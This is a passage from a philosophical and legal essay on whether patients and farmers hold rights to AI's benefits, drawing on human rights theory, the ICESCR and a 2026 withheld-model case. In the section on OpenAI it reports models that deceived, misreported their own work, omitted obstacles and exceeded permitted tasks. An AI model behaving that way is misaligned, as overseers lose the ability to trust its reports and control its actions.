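The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen is less concerned with identifying a particular duty-bearer. In the lecture *Children and Human Rights*, he says that human rights give any agent who can help reasons to act, and that society's obligations to children include imperfect ones. *Amartya Sen* (Bruenig 2013) quotes a passage in which he compares asserting a human right to asserting that happiness is important. For Sen, asserting a right means saying that a freedom matters and that "we must seriously consider" how to help each other realise it.

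Sen's *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights* (2004) describes the resulting duty as one of "reasonable consideration". People who could help must consider how important the freedom is compared with other demands on them, how much difference they could make alone or with others, and what they can expect others to do. Suppose twenty organisations could each have easily advised Joseph, but nobody in any of them thought of it. Sen's account fits the common moral reaction that "Nobody told us it was our job" would be a poor excuse. O'Neill replies that no one has a claim to the help such a duty calls for, so Joseph can't say that any of the twenty owed it to him.

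Collins also objects, using a maxim from the philosopher James Griffin, that a right and its corresponding duty have the same content. If others owe Joseph only reasonable consideration, that is all he has a right to. An organisation that thought carefully about smallholders but decided to fund village schools instead has then given him everything he had a right to, even though he still has no adviser.

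She nevertheless thinks Sen was close to a better view, and proposes human rights to "socioeconomic consideration". For each basic good, such as healthcare or education, every agent owes every human being three things. The agent must form a reasonable belief about what, if anything, it should do to further that good. It must not treat the person inequitably while working this out. If it concludes that it should take a step that would help the person, it must take that step.

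To remove Sen's discretion, Collins adds four tests. Imagine a developer that can give a block of computing time to research on malaria, on Ana's disease or on another rare disease, or to a new advertising product. The first test requires the developer to reasonably believe that its choice will bring somebody closer to having healthcare, which rules out advertising. The second requires it to reasonably believe that the choice wouldn't be wrong. The third requires that no other available choice have a higher expected value. If malaria research has the highest, the developer must choose it, and Ana has no complaint. The fourth requires the developer to draw lots between the two rare diseases if they tie for the highest expected value. A chief executive who instead picked the other disease because it had been in the news would wrong Ana, even though the draw would have given her only an even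 chance.

This is an ingenious way to give Ana a real claim without an institution. It can even give her a claim to a particular system, but the conditions are demanding. A developer that deliberated properly would have to conclude that training the model was the best thing it could do for healthcare, and that training it wasn't wrong. The second condition is a particular problem for opponents of restrictions, because Collins says that an option automatically fails it if the agent is reasonably unsure whether the option is wrong. So a developer with reasonable doubts about whether its next training run exposes people to grave risk can't owe Ana that run. It would have to help in another way, perhaps by giving the researchers who study her disease access to an existing model.

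The third test has its own drawback, since most people think that the rich woman who supports a hospice in Lisbon has done her duty and needn't prove that no other charity would have done more good with the money. Collins softens the test by letting the burden on the agent lower an option's value, but the agent must still choose the best option on the list. Anyone who finds this too strict will go back to something like Sen's duty, which again leaves Joseph with an important interest but no claim to a system.

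On enforcement, Collins suggests that public criticism and a bad conscience may be the only proportionate ways to make people deliberate properly. Still, the rights she describes hold against every agent, including public bodies. If the officials who ordered the halt never considered patients, Ana could say that they wronged her by ignoring her interests, but she couldn't infer that the halt itself wronged her.

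### Shared duties and back-up duties

Elizabeth Ashford, a moral philosopher, argues that people can suffer violations of their rights even if nobody can match each victim to a culprit. She says, in a line Collins quotes, that a group may be responsible for many violations although "we cannot single out the perpetrator of a particular victim's right violation". For example, if ten factories illegally pour the same solvent into a river and forty people downstream fall ill, there may be no fact about which factory made which person ill, because the solvent mixes. It would still be absurd to conclude that nobody had violated the victims' rights.

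Ashford is surely right that wrongs of this kind exist. But in the river case each factory already had a duty not to pour solvent into the water, and the only uncertainty is how their breaches connect to the victims. In Joseph's case, the dispute is over whether any of the organisations that might have advised him had a duty to do so. Ashford's argument doesn't help Ana with the halt itself either, because everybody knows who ordered it, and her difficulty is that the order breached no duty owed to her.

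Someone could adapt the argument to claim that several organisations share a duty to Joseph. The developer might have to adapt its model, the telephone company to carry the calls and the ministry to check the advice against local soils. Collins raises a difficulty for shared duties in general. If some members of a group do their part, or more, and others do nothing, it is false that the whole group wronged the person who goes without. If the developer adapts the model and the ministry never checks the advice, Joseph's complaint is against the ministry. So we need to know what each organisation owed Joseph to say who wronged him, and once each has a fixed share, the duty has been allocated.

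James Nickel, a philosopher of human rights, arranges duties in layers. As Collins describes his approach, institutions pair people with those who must serve them and name back-ups in case those first responsible fail. Joseph's own ministry might come first, a regional development bank second and foreign governments third. The parents and community in Raz's example are ordered similarly. This arrangement would answer one of O'Neill's later worries, that some states are too weak to secure their people's rights, since the back-ups would have to act if Joseph's government failed.

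But somebody has to set the order in which institutions must act. Without one, there is no more reason for the development bank to be second in line than for the telephone company to be. Collins endorses the philosopher Pablo Gilabert's objection that the approach depends on particular institutions and so can't show that people have these rights simply as human beings. Joseph has no such institutions, so Nickel's layers describe only what a good arrangement would look like. Joseph has a claim to have that arrangement created only if somebody, most plausibly his own state, already has a duty to him to create it. A claim to the adviser itself would require an order already in force that included the adviser and set a date by which the first in line had to provide it.

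Nickel might not be persuaded by this. Cruft quotes his warning against putting much weight on whether a human right is "a right in a strict sense", since a narrow framework would serve the human rights movement badly. That attitude is reasonable for a movement that wants governments to take poverty and illness seriously, but it doesn't help somebody who accuses a regulator of wronging Ana, for the same reason that Feinberg's manifesto rights didn't. Cruft himself thinks there is some reason to keep human rights as genuine rights, though he finds that reason "interestingly inconclusive".

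Layers also raise the question of how many duties go with one right. Many philosophers and human rights bodies think, as Shue does, that one right can have several. Phillips (2020) argues in *The Structure of Human Rights* that each right has only one, because people can release others from one duty and still hold them to the rest. Suppose Ana tells her health ministry that she doesn't want a place in any trial but still expects it to fund research. If she has a single right to the benefits of science, it is inaccurate to say either that she waived it or that she didn't. If she has two rights, we can say that she waived one and kept the other.

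A ministry may clearly owe Ana access to medicines that doctors already use, but it doesn't follow that the ministry, or anyone else, owes her a model that nobody has trained. This holds even if both are described as part of one large right. Supporters of her claim to the model have to argue for that duty separately.

### Whether humanity can owe anyone anything

Perhaps everyone together has the duty, and it was a mistake to look for a particular agent who has it. Bill Wringe argues that the right to subsistence places a duty on humanity as a group, and Martha Nussbaum has also written of a collective obligation of humanity. According to Collins, Wringe supports the idea with a case in which a toddler is drowning and two bystanders could save her only by acting together. Each should clearly take steps to coordinate with the other, but neither can have a duty to save her, since neither can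 do it alone. Wringe therefore explains their individual duties to coordinate by the pair's duty to save her.

Collins thinks the pair's duty is unnecessary. If either bystander takes a first step, the other will probably respond and the toddler will probably live, which is reason enough for each to take it. This explanation seems sufficient for two people on a beach, but it works less well for eight billion strangers, because one person's first step towards curing Ana's disease has almost no chance of getting the others to join in. Wringe's view handles this case better, since a duty of humanity as a whole wouldn't shrink with each person's chance of success. But it's unclear what such a duty would require any of the eight billion to do.

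Collins's other objections are more damaging. Humanity has no procedure for making decisions, so it can't intend or try to do anything. It would be wrong to blame all of humanity for Joseph's lack of advice if some people had done their share and more. And nobody could enforce the duty against everyone, while enforcing it against a few would require reasons for choosing them. The duty is also odd because Ana and Joseph belong to humanity, so on a literal reading each of them owes part of it to themselves. A defender could limit the group to people who are able to help, but would then have to answer O'Neill's question of which people owe help and how much.

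"Humanity owes Ana a cure" is probably best understood to mean that many people each ought to do something about diseases like hers. That may be true and important, but it doesn't identify an agent that could have trained a model by the end of the year and failed to.

Collins accepts, however, that states and companies can have duties of their own, because they have cabinets and boards that can weigh reasons and act on them. But one organisation often can't deliver the good by itself. In 2016 she gave the example of healthcare in Gaza. She doubted that Hamas could guarantee it, because Egypt and Israel had a part in controlling the border and therefore the supply of equipment. Each of the three might owe people there some help, or an attempt to coordinate with the others, but none could owe them guaranteed healthcare, because none could bring about coordination alone.

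The same reasoning suggests a more promising duty, to form a group that can act or to reform one that acts badly. Collins expects this will very often be the best step open to an agent. In Joseph's case, the developer, the telephone company and the ministry may each be unable to provide the adviser alone, but any of them could call the other two. If none does, Joseph can fairly complain, on Collins's view, that nobody tried to organise the service. His complaint is against any of them whose honest deliberation would have led it to call. He could complain that a joint body had failed to provide the adviser on time only if the three had first formed it, given it the task and put it in a position to deliver.

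In *Beyond Claim-Rights*, Kahn (2020) argues that to call something a human right is to say that governing bodies should give its guarantee priority over most other concerns, and that all moral agents have weighty duties to work towards a social and political order that guarantees it to everyone. On this view, human rights aren't claims in Hohfeld's sense. The reach of these duties depends on what existing agents can reasonably be expected to achieve together in the medium term. So healthcare could be a human right even if no one can provide it for everybody today, as long as people could build the organisations that would.

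Kahn also asks O'Neill's side why a requirement should matter less merely because no identifiable person has to fulfil it. It need not matter less, since a government could properly put research into Ana's disease ahead of repaying a minor debt, even though the creditor has a claim and Ana doesn't. (Whether an interest like hers could also come before a duty of safety is a harder question, which belongs with the conflict between AI's benefits and its dangers.) But Kahn derives her duties by giving up the direct link between a human right and a duty owed to its holder. If people fail to build the institutions, they act wrongly and Ana is among those who suffer, but nothing in Kahn's account shows that they wronged *her*. It would take a further argument to turn the duty to build institutions into Ana's claim.

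Timing also matters. Joseph can benefit from an advisory service that opens in three years, but Ana dies during the halt, and a research fund that someone only started setting up that year would almost certainly have come too late for her.

### How far the objection reaches

Jesse Tomalty's *The force of the claimability objection to the human right to subsistence* (2014) sorts the replies into two groups. Some, like Tasioulas's, deny that a right has to be claimable, while others say the right to subsistence is claimable after all. Tomalty argues that both kinds of reply fail if one understands the right in the conventional way. Her doctoral thesis, *On subsistence and human rights* (2012), describes the right, conventionally understood, as a fundamental right to a basic standard of living, with access to the material means of subsistence, and says most people think it brings duties of protection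 and assistance.

If she is right, that weakens the case for a human right to AI's benefits, because a right to subsistence is much easier to defend. Everybody needs food, and people have long known how to grow and deliver it, whereas Ana's cure may not be possible and Joseph can live without his adviser.

Tomalty thinks an alternative, "practical" interpretation can vindicate talk of a right to subsistence. Kahn reads her as recommending that states be the duty-bearers, which is how international human rights institutions already treat them. Her later chapter, *The Link between Subsistence and Human Rights*, examines the argument that anyone who believes in any human rights must also accept a right to subsistence. She finds that the argument fails to establish a moral right, but that a modified version might support a legal one.

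So the objection seems to apply to rights to goods and services that people are supposed to have simply because they are human, but not to rights that a state or a treaty creates. To use a right created by a state or a treaty against the halt, Ana would need a state that had accepted a duty to provide the benefits of research. The terms of that duty would have to be definite enough to cover a model whose training another public body, or even another country, had stopped.

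## Whether states owe people the benefits of AI

Most lawyers would say the state owes people the benefits of science. States can tax, run hospitals and make rules for companies, and only states can join the main human rights treaties. The relevant treaty is the United Nations' *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), in force since January 1976. To rely on it, Ana has to show that her state is a member, what members agreed to do, and that the state's duties cover a model that nobody has finished training.

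### What member states agreed to do

Article 15 recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress. It also requires states to take steps to conserve, develop and spread science (15(2)) and to respect the freedom that research needs (15(3)). In 15(4), states recognise the benefits of international scientific cooperation. In Article 2(1), states make the promise that O'Neill discusses, to work towards fully realising the rights as far as their resources allow, through international assistance as well as their own efforts. Article 4 lets states limit the rights under certain conditions.

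The fullest guide to these short provisions is *General comment No. 25 on science and economic, social and cultural rights* (2020), by the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the independent experts who monitor the Covenant. The Committee's general comments don't bind states, as Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann point out in *Innovating in uncharted terrain*, so a government may reject the Committee's reading without breaking the treaty.

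The Committee divides a state's obligations into duties to respect, protect and fulfil the right (paragraph 41), much as Shue does. A ministry that blocked a medical chatbot for no good reason would fail to *respect* Ana's right, because states must not interfere with it directly or indirectly (paragraph 42). A ministry that did nothing when private laboratories shut disabled people out of their trials would fail to *protect* the right (paragraph 43). To *fulfil* it, the state has to pass laws, spend money and provide remedies (paragraph 45), and use the maximum of its resources to remove the hurdles that keep people from benefiting from new technologies (paragraph 47).

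Several passages seem to support Ana strongly. The Committee says that the right requires scientific progress to be "actually taking place", and that states should use their own resources and coordinate other actors to ensure this (paragraph 16). States should promote research that creates new medical applications (paragraph 67). The *core obligations*, which states must meet as a priority, include giving people access to the applications of science that are critical to health, and putting public research money where the need is greatest (paragraph 52). Joseph can cite the advice that states should favour innovations that serve the poor (paragraph 37) and consult small farmers about agricultural research (paragraph 65).

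The duties are less definite than they first appear. In health, a state must provide "the best available applications" of science (paragraph 70), which don't include treatments that nobody has discovered. The core obligation on research covers how states allocate public resources, but a private company would pay for the training run that might help Ana. States also have "a wide margin of discretion" over which steps to take (paragraph 85). If Ana's health ministry pays for ordinary laboratory work on her disease and spends nothing on AI, she would struggle to argue that it has taken the wrong step.

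Even so, the Committee requires states to begin taking "deliberate, concrete and targeted" steps at once or reasonably soon, although it allows full realisation of the right to take time (paragraph 23). A state that fails to meet a core obligation has to show that it made every reasonable effort (paragraph 51), so Ana wouldn't have to prove that officials neglected her. If Joseph's government has never taken steps to bring modern advice to small farmers, it is already in breach of the Covenant.

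### The dangers of AI within the same right

The Committee adopted its comment in early 2020, and the passage on new technologies (paragraphs 72–76) reflects the worries of that time. The Committee expects AI to bring enormous gains in productivity, but also unemployment and discrimination by algorithms. States must adopt policies that expand the benefits while reducing the risks. The Committee wants global regulation because separate national rules would leave gaps (paragraph 74). It also wants states to require big technology companies to check for and prevent harm to human rights (paragraph 75), and to regulate the ownership and control of data (paragraph 76).

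In its passage on international cooperation, the Committee lists AI-based autonomous weapons, nuclear weapons and climate change among the threats that no state can handle alone, and says that states should promote multilateral agreements to prevent them (paragraph 81). It doesn't mention systems that escape human control. But if frontier training is as dangerous as supporters of a halt believe, an agreement to slow it would be the kind the Committee had in mind.

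The comment also endorses the *precautionary principle*, under which states should act to avoid or reduce unacceptable harm that an action may cause, even without full scientific certainty (paragraph 56). Unacceptable harm includes threats to human life and damage that is serious and effectively irreversible, and an engineered pandemic would be both. The Committee adds that precaution should not prevent beneficial scientific progress. It also says that the principle applies more broadly to the use of scientific results than to research itself, which states may limit only under Article 4 (paragraph 57).

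It therefore matters whether a training run counts as research or use. Developers train larger models partly to find out what such models can do, which sounds like research, but they also intend to sell the result. The distinction works badly for experiments that are dangerous in themselves. A laboratory that makes a virus more infectious is doing research, and the virus can escape before anyone has applied the findings. The Committee partly recognises this when it asks states to apply precaution to research that carries risks to health (paragraph 71). The same reasoning should cover a training run if the model could do damage before its release, but a state has much less reason to stop the training if the danger begins only when customers get access.

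The international lawyer Samantha Besson (2023) observes in *Anticipation under the Human Right to Science* that the duties under this right include both preventing the risks of science and promoting its benefits, and that nobody had yet clarified the resulting tension. *International cooperation under the human right to science*, Besson's introduction to a later book, describes three groups of rights within it: equal rights to take part in science, to share in its benefits and to be protected from its negative effects. She names AI among the fields of research that could cause serious and irreversible harm but are too uncertain for the usual methods of managing risk, which rely on probabilities.

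A government that orders a halt can therefore claim to be carrying out the right to science. Ana might reply that she would give up her own protection, since she will die without a cure anyway. She may well be entitled to waive a duty the state owes her. But she can't waive the same duty to her neighbours, and the state can't let the run go ahead for her without exposing them to it too.

### Which states have joined

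By February 2024 the Covenant had 172 parties, including China and the United Kingdom. China attached a statement about trade unions to its ratification, but the statement does not affect the article on science. The United States, home to most of the companies that train frontier models, signed the Covenant on 5 October 1977, according to Encyclopedia.com's *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*. As of February 2024, it was one of four countries that had signed but not ratified it.

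Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed a treaty should not defeat its object and purpose while deciding whether to ratify it. A twelve-month halt on one kind of computation would hardly do that to the Covenant, which also covers work, housing, food and schooling. An American halt would therefore not breach any duty under the Covenant, however much it harmed Ana.

A lawyer acting for her could try two other arguments. The Committee bases the duty to cooperate partly on Articles 55 and 56 of the United Nations Charter (paragraph 77), which bind the United States as a member. But these articles commit members only to work together for higher living standards, better health and respect for human rights, so they don't imply that an American regulator owes a patient a training run.

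Customary law, which can bind states that haven't signed a treaty, looks more promising. In *The Human Right to Science* (2026), the Swiss lawyer Monika Plozza treats the rights in the Universal Declaration as customary law, including the right to share in scientific advancement. Many lawyers accept this for the bans on slavery and torture but doubt it for the Declaration as a whole. Even if Plozza is right, Ana would face much the same argument about justification as under the Covenant, because Article 29(2) lets states limit the Declaration's rights by law to protect other people's rights and the general welfare.

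### Duties that stop at the border

Suppose Ana lives in Manchester and the model that might help her is in California. Besson's 2015 article *Science without Borders and the Boundaries of Human Rights* addresses this kind of problem. A state owes human rights duties to the people within its *jurisdiction*, meaning those over whom it has effective control, usually because they are on its territory. But a discovery in one country may depend on data from a second and treat patients in a third, so a state that looks after only its own residents can't secure their share of the benefits by itself.

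Achermann and Besson (2023), in *International cooperation under the human right to science*, conclude that states owe people the right to science jointly. They describe science as a public good that people produce by taking part in it. In their view, each state keeps its duties to its own people, but states must decide together what those duties require, who performs which part and how to share the burden fairly. A joint duty of states is more plausible than a duty of all humanity, since states can decide and act, and each has a definite population to answer to.

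In the same article, Achermann and Besson separate *duties* from *responsibilities*. The United Kingdom owes its duties to Ana. Other members of the Covenant have a responsibility to help it carry them out, but they owe that help to their fellow states, not to her. In Hohfeld's terms, if France, also a member, refuses to share research that British hospitals need, the claim against France belongs to other states. Ana, like the bakery's customer, would suffer from a wrong done to somebody else.

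The Committee also says that states have obligations beyond their borders when they negotiate agreements or vote in international organisations (paragraph 83), and that they must regulate the multinational companies they can control, including what those companies do abroad (paragraph 84). If the United States joined the Covenant, it might have to stop an American developer from violating Joseph's rights. But a duty to stop companies from doing harm abroad doesn't require a state to let them train every AI system that might do some good there.

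Achermann and Besson find the comment disappointingly vague on cooperation more generally. The Committee announces a "reinforced duty" to cooperate but then mostly writes that states "should" do things, which leaves unclear whether they have any legal duty. It distinguishes developed from developing states but doesn't allocate tasks among them, and it doesn't explain how the duty could bind companies. It says poorer countries should have "adequate" access to research results without saying how much is adequate.

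These are O'Neill's complaints in legal terms, but Achermann and Besson draw a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that states already have a duty to build international institutions for science, which would then specify and allocate the remaining duties, though they admit that the framework "still remains to be developed". On their view, Ana's government is failing in a duty if it makes no effort to build such institutions. But until those institutions exist, no foreign state is responsible for supplying her with a model.

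### Too many actors

Plozza rejects the idea, which she traces to 2015, that the "unbounded" nature of science is in tension with the "bounded" nature of human rights. She thinks the duty-bearers are hard to identify because many bodies produce and distribute science, and because lawyers haven't examined closely enough what each one does. She sorts these bodies into four groups: the state; its agents, such as public universities and funding bodies; international organisations, such as the World Trade Organization; and non-state actors, including companies, individual researchers, publishers and private foundations.

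Ana benefits most from the second group. Under the international law of state responsibility, a state is responsible for the actions of its organs and of private bodies that exercise public authority or act under its direction. If an independent research council acts for the British state, a minister couldn't excuse the neglect of Ana's disease by saying that the council sets the priorities. The same rules would make a state responsible for a halt ordered by a specialised AI agency.

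Plozza is more cautious about private developers. Only states sign human rights treaties, so the Covenant applies to companies mainly by requiring states to protect people from them. She uses "obligations" for responsibilities that courts can enforce and "duties" for wider moral or social expectations, and much of what she expects from companies is a duty in this sense. She ends by calling the right to science a "shared task" for all four groups, but this doesn't help Joseph until someone decides what each group must do.

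Besson and Plozza disagree less than they seem to, since both treat states as the main duty-bearers and want clearer rules for everyone else. They describe different obstacles, and Ana faces both because the developer is a private company abroad. If a British public laboratory were training the model instead, her government could settle who must do what by adopting a budget and a mandate, without waiting for an international institution.

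### United Nations work since 2024

Alexandra Xanthaki, then the United Nations special rapporteur on cultural rights, reported to the Human Rights Council in February 2024 on what she called the right to participate in science. Besson explains that the Universal Declaration recognised a right to *share in* scientific advancement, which the French, Spanish and Russian versions render as participation, but the Covenant reduced this to enjoying the benefits. Xanthaki's report takes the wider view that the right includes participation, as the Committee did in 2020. Besson also cites an advisory opinion on the climate emergency that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights gave in May 2025.

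On this reading, people have a right to take part in decisions about the direction of science (paragraph 10 of General Comment 25) as well as to receive its products. When a technology is controversial, the Committee wants governments to publish its risks and potential so that society can decide, after public deliberation, whether the risks are acceptable (paragraph 57). This process gives a say to both patients and people who fear what the next model might do, without favouring either side in advance.

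In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and in July a Chinese one on helping countries build the capacity to use AI. Both encourage states to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, which is Joseph's concern. The American resolution also calls on states not to use AI systems that pose undue risks to human rights. The resolutions are not binding and do not specify which country must provide which system to whom.

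Joseph could also appeal to the right to development, which the General Assembly declared in 1986 with only the United States voting against it. The Declaration makes states primarily responsible for creating conditions in which people can develop. It supports the complaint that Joseph can already make under the Covenant against a government that makes no arrangements, but it adds no duty to supply a telephone adviser by harvest time.

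### What Ana could demand

If Ana lives in Manchester, she can demand that the British government have a research plan that takes diseases like hers into account (paragraph 87), and that it give her access to existing medical tools so far as its resources allow. She can also demand that, before ordering a halt, it publish its reasons and give patients a chance to argue against them. These duties largely meet O'Neill's requirement, because an identified state owes them to the people living in it. None of them requires the state to give her a cure or to let a particular company train a particular model.

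She could still argue that a British halt interferes with her right. The duty to respect covers indirect interference, and the Committee presumes that *retrogressive measures*, which undo progress already made, are not permissible (paragraph 24). It gives the removal of policies necessary for developing science as an example. A halt might well count, and the government would then have to show that it was necessary, proportionate and no longer than the danger required. (Whether someone as far from the training run as Ana can complain of being blocked belongs to the discussion of regulators.)

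Under Article 4, a limit on the right must have a basis in law, promote the general welfare in a democratic society and be compatible with the nature of the right. The Committee takes this to mean that the state must leave the core obligations intact and choose the least restrictive measure that achieves its aim, and that the burdens should not outweigh the benefits (paragraph 21). The state also bears a strict burden of justifying any limit on the content of research (paragraph 22). A halt restricts the tools researchers can use more than the questions they can study, but a careful government would still prepare to meet that burden.

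The case would probably depend on whether a less restrictive measure would be enough. Suppose the only danger is that criminals will use a released model to design viruses. The government could allow supervised training, forbid release until the model passed a test, and meanwhile let selected researchers use it to study Ana's disease. A total halt would be hard to defend. If the model might escape control during training, supervision might not be enough. The government should still consider exempting small, specialised biology models if they help medicine without adding much danger. A developer's promise to use a frontier model for medicine would hardly justify exempting its training run, because the model's general abilities could serve other purposes.

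The final step of the test compares burdens and benefits, and Ana had hoped that a right would spare her this comparison. The government weighs her lost chance of a cure, together with other patients' losses, against the reduction in danger. The Covenant helps her by requiring the government to give reasons and look for milder measures. It doesn't let her veto a halt that passes the test, even if she dies before the halt ends.

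So a halt doesn't breach the Covenant merely because it lasts a year and delays medical research. It would probably comply if Parliament authorised it on published evidence of grave danger, set a fixed end and exempted low-risk medical work. An open-ended order that officials issued without legal authority, or without considering a milder rule, would not comply. Ana would have the same claims on paper in China, which is also a party, but she might have far less chance to challenge the government.

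Enforcement would be difficult in Manchester too. The Committee insists that courts can and should enforce the right (paragraph 89), but British courts don't enforce a treaty that Parliament hasn't written into domestic law. A separate protocol lets individuals complain to the Committee, but neither the United Kingdom nor China has joined it.

If the United States imposes the halt, which is most likely because the developers are there, Ana has no claim against it under the Covenant, whether she lives in Manchester or Chicago. If she lives in Manchester, she could ask her own government to press the US government for a medical exemption, fund research with existing models and keep those models available in British hospitals.

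Joseph may be able to demand more. If his state belongs to the Covenant, a halt in California doesn't excuse it from helping small farmers, especially if a modest existing model in his language would be enough. He could ask what his agriculture ministry has done so far. If it has done nothing, it can't blame the halt.

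## Whether AI developers owe people the benefits of AI

Developers never joined the Covenant, but they build the models. If one of them owed Ana a model, an official halt would force it to break that duty, and critics of restrictions could then point to who owed it. In September 2026 a developer voluntarily held back a model, which provides a useful test of whether such a duty exists.

### The model that OpenAI withheld

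On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. The model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It sometimes failed to report its actions accurately, and it went beyond the tasks it had permission for. It also relied on outside tools when that was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI withheld the model voluntarily, without an order from any public body.

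OpenAI never released that model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released a newer one, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. In the meantime, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, according to its own list of releases.

Suppose Ana died on 1 November. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had predicted that the earlier GPT-6 Astra would drive a boom in scientific discovery. If he was right, GPT-6.1 Astra might have helped researchers too, and scrapping its release removed some small chance that they would find a treatment in time. Did OpenAI wrong Ana by removing that chance?

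- P1: If Ana had a claim against OpenAI to GPT-6.1 Astra in October, OpenAI breached a duty to her by withholding it.
- P2: OpenAI breached no duty to her.
- Conclusion: Ana had no claim against OpenAI to that model.

P1 applies correlativity to a single case. P2 is a judgement, though most people would probably share it. It would be odd to say that OpenAI broke a duty to patients by withholding a model that misreported its own work, which is a serious fault in a research assistant. Anyone who already believes that Ana had a claim will reject P2, so the argument can't settle the matter by itself. But they would then have to explain how OpenAI came to have the duty.

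The conclusion also leaves open whether OpenAI owes Ana or Joseph something other than this model by this date. And releasing a model doesn't give everyone access to it. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), OpenAI offered GPT-6.2 Astra to subscribers on four ChatGPT plans, and to software developers at $8 per million input tokens (chunks of text) and $40 per million output tokens. Joseph has no subscription, so he would need a claim to access as well as to a release.

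### Whether safety excused a real duty

A defender of Ana's claim might answer that OpenAI did have a duty to release the model, but the safety problem excused it. If a surgeon postpones Ana's operation because the steriliser has broken down, he doesn't wrong her, but she still had a claim to the operation. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson would say that the surgeon *infringes* her claim but doesn't *violate* it, since he is right to postpone. Perhaps OpenAI also infringed Ana's claim without violating it.

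But someone who justifiably infringes a right normally still owes something to the person who holds it. The surgeon owes Ana an explanation and a new date, and he should send her to another hospital if waiting would be dangerous. OpenAI gave its reasons to journalists, but it would be surprising if it also owed an explanation to every patient whose disease the model might have helped someone study, or had to find those patients another company's model in the meantime.

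Suppose instead that GPT-6.1 Astra had passed every test and OpenAI had dropped it because the same computing power would earn more from generating images. That looks like an ordinary business decision. If safety was what excused OpenAI for dropping Astra, dropping it for profit should be obviously wrong, as it would be for the surgeon to cancel in order to play golf. A critic could fairly say that OpenAI had done too little good with its resources, but it's hard to see why Ana in particular would have a complaint.

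The defender could say instead that the duty to release a model applies only once it is safe enough. OpenAI would then have complied in September, and the voluntary-stop test would not count against the duty. But at present developers mostly decide for themselves what is safe enough. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything regarding safety and alignment involves "a trade-off". In this case, Mint reports, OpenAI had to weigh a model's persistence with hard tasks against the risk that it would do things nobody had authorised.

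The successor has some similar faults. The two GPT-6.2 models leave out obstacles more often when they report on their work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's own safety documentation. In early tests they also resisted attempts to get round their rules less well than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI adjusted the limits on what they refuse, said it was investigating the omissions, and released both models. That may have been reasonable, but if the developer can decide for itself when its duty begins, Ana can demand very little. A duty to release safe models also doesn't count against an official halt, because a halt covers models whose safety is in dispute.

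### Whether the power to help creates a duty

*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the fullest argument that developers owe people something. Iason Gabriel works for one such developer, Google DeepMind. The two philosophers defend the Central Claim, that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies, meaning those that can transform many parts of life and create enormous value. They think AI may well be one. They argue that people must actually receive something, perhaps a free service, an affordable product or a share of the money, and not just an opportunity to benefit.

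Their first argument starts from human rights to basic goods such as food, healthcare and schooling. Sometimes a technology is the only way to secure these, as a medicine may be during an epidemic. They think the need then overrides the owner's right to exclusive control, and they would extend the argument to a technology that is the best feasible way to meet the need but not the only one. They admit that AI isn't yet necessary in most of its uses, though it could become so as hospitals and schools come to depend on it.

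As they acknowledge, the argument gives people no further claim once their basic needs are met. It may support Joseph's claim to advice that would help him feed his family better if he lives on two dollars a day, but not if he already has enough and wants a larger income. Ana's need is basic, but a training run would help meet it only very indirectly.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh see two ways AI developers could have a duty to provide people with the benefits of AI. If states have the duty first and fail to meet it, it passes to whoever is most able to help. If everyone has the duty from the start, developers have it too, but only as an imperfect duty. They should do their fair share, and perhaps more when others do nothing.

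The imperfect duty doesn't give Ana a claim in O'Neill's sense, for the reason O'Neill gives against all such duties. The other route looks more promising because it assigns the duty to particular agents. But several companies train frontier models, and the argument doesn't establish which of them must step in if Ana's government fails her. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also leave open whether the benefit should come through markets, public services, gifts or redistribution. Their "claim" is better understood as a standard for judging how societies share the gains from technology, and a society could fall badly short of that standard without any one company having wronged Ana.

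Their other arguments avoid the ceiling but are less closely tied to particular people. One is that if an agent can do something extraordinarily good at little cost to itself, it should. OpenAI could perhaps do this for Joseph. Rojas gives the price of GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of the two new models, as $2 per million tokens in and $10 per million out. If each of Joseph's questions uses 3,000 tokens in and 500 out, it costs 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 cents, and a hundred questions a season cost $1.10. For 300 million farmers, the bill would be $330 million a season, not counting telephone lines, translation or knowledge of local soils.

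A company seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion might well be able to afford that. But this duty is also imperfect, so the company could spend the same money on vaccines instead.

#### Miller on who must put things right

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite the political philosopher David Miller when they say that duties pass to those with the capacity to fulfil them, but Miller gives capacity a smaller role. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), he asks who has *remedial responsibility* for a bad situation, meaning a special responsibility to put it right. He lists six ties that can connect an agent to the people who suffer. The agent may be to blame for their situation, be responsible for it without being to blame, or merely have caused it. The agent may also have benefited from it, have the capacity to remedy it, or belong to the same community as the people suffering. When these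 ties point to different agents, Miller says we have to weigh them, and he offers no formula for doing so.

OpenAI didn't cause Ana's disease, doesn't profit from it, and doesn't belong to any special community with her. Its only connection to her is its capacity to help, which is weak because it can offer only a chance of helping some researcher. Her health ministry belongs to her political community and has doctors, hospitals and a budget, so on Miller's approach it is clearly the better candidate for the responsibility to help her.

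Joseph's case could turn out differently because he sells crops, and Michael Brickman expects AI to lower the price of farm goods. If a developer's products ruined Joseph's market while the developer grew rich, it would be connected to him by causation and benefit as well as capacity. Miller's approach might then make it responsible for helping him adjust. But that help would remedy a loss AI had caused, and wouldn't show that a developer owed Joseph anything for withholding a model.

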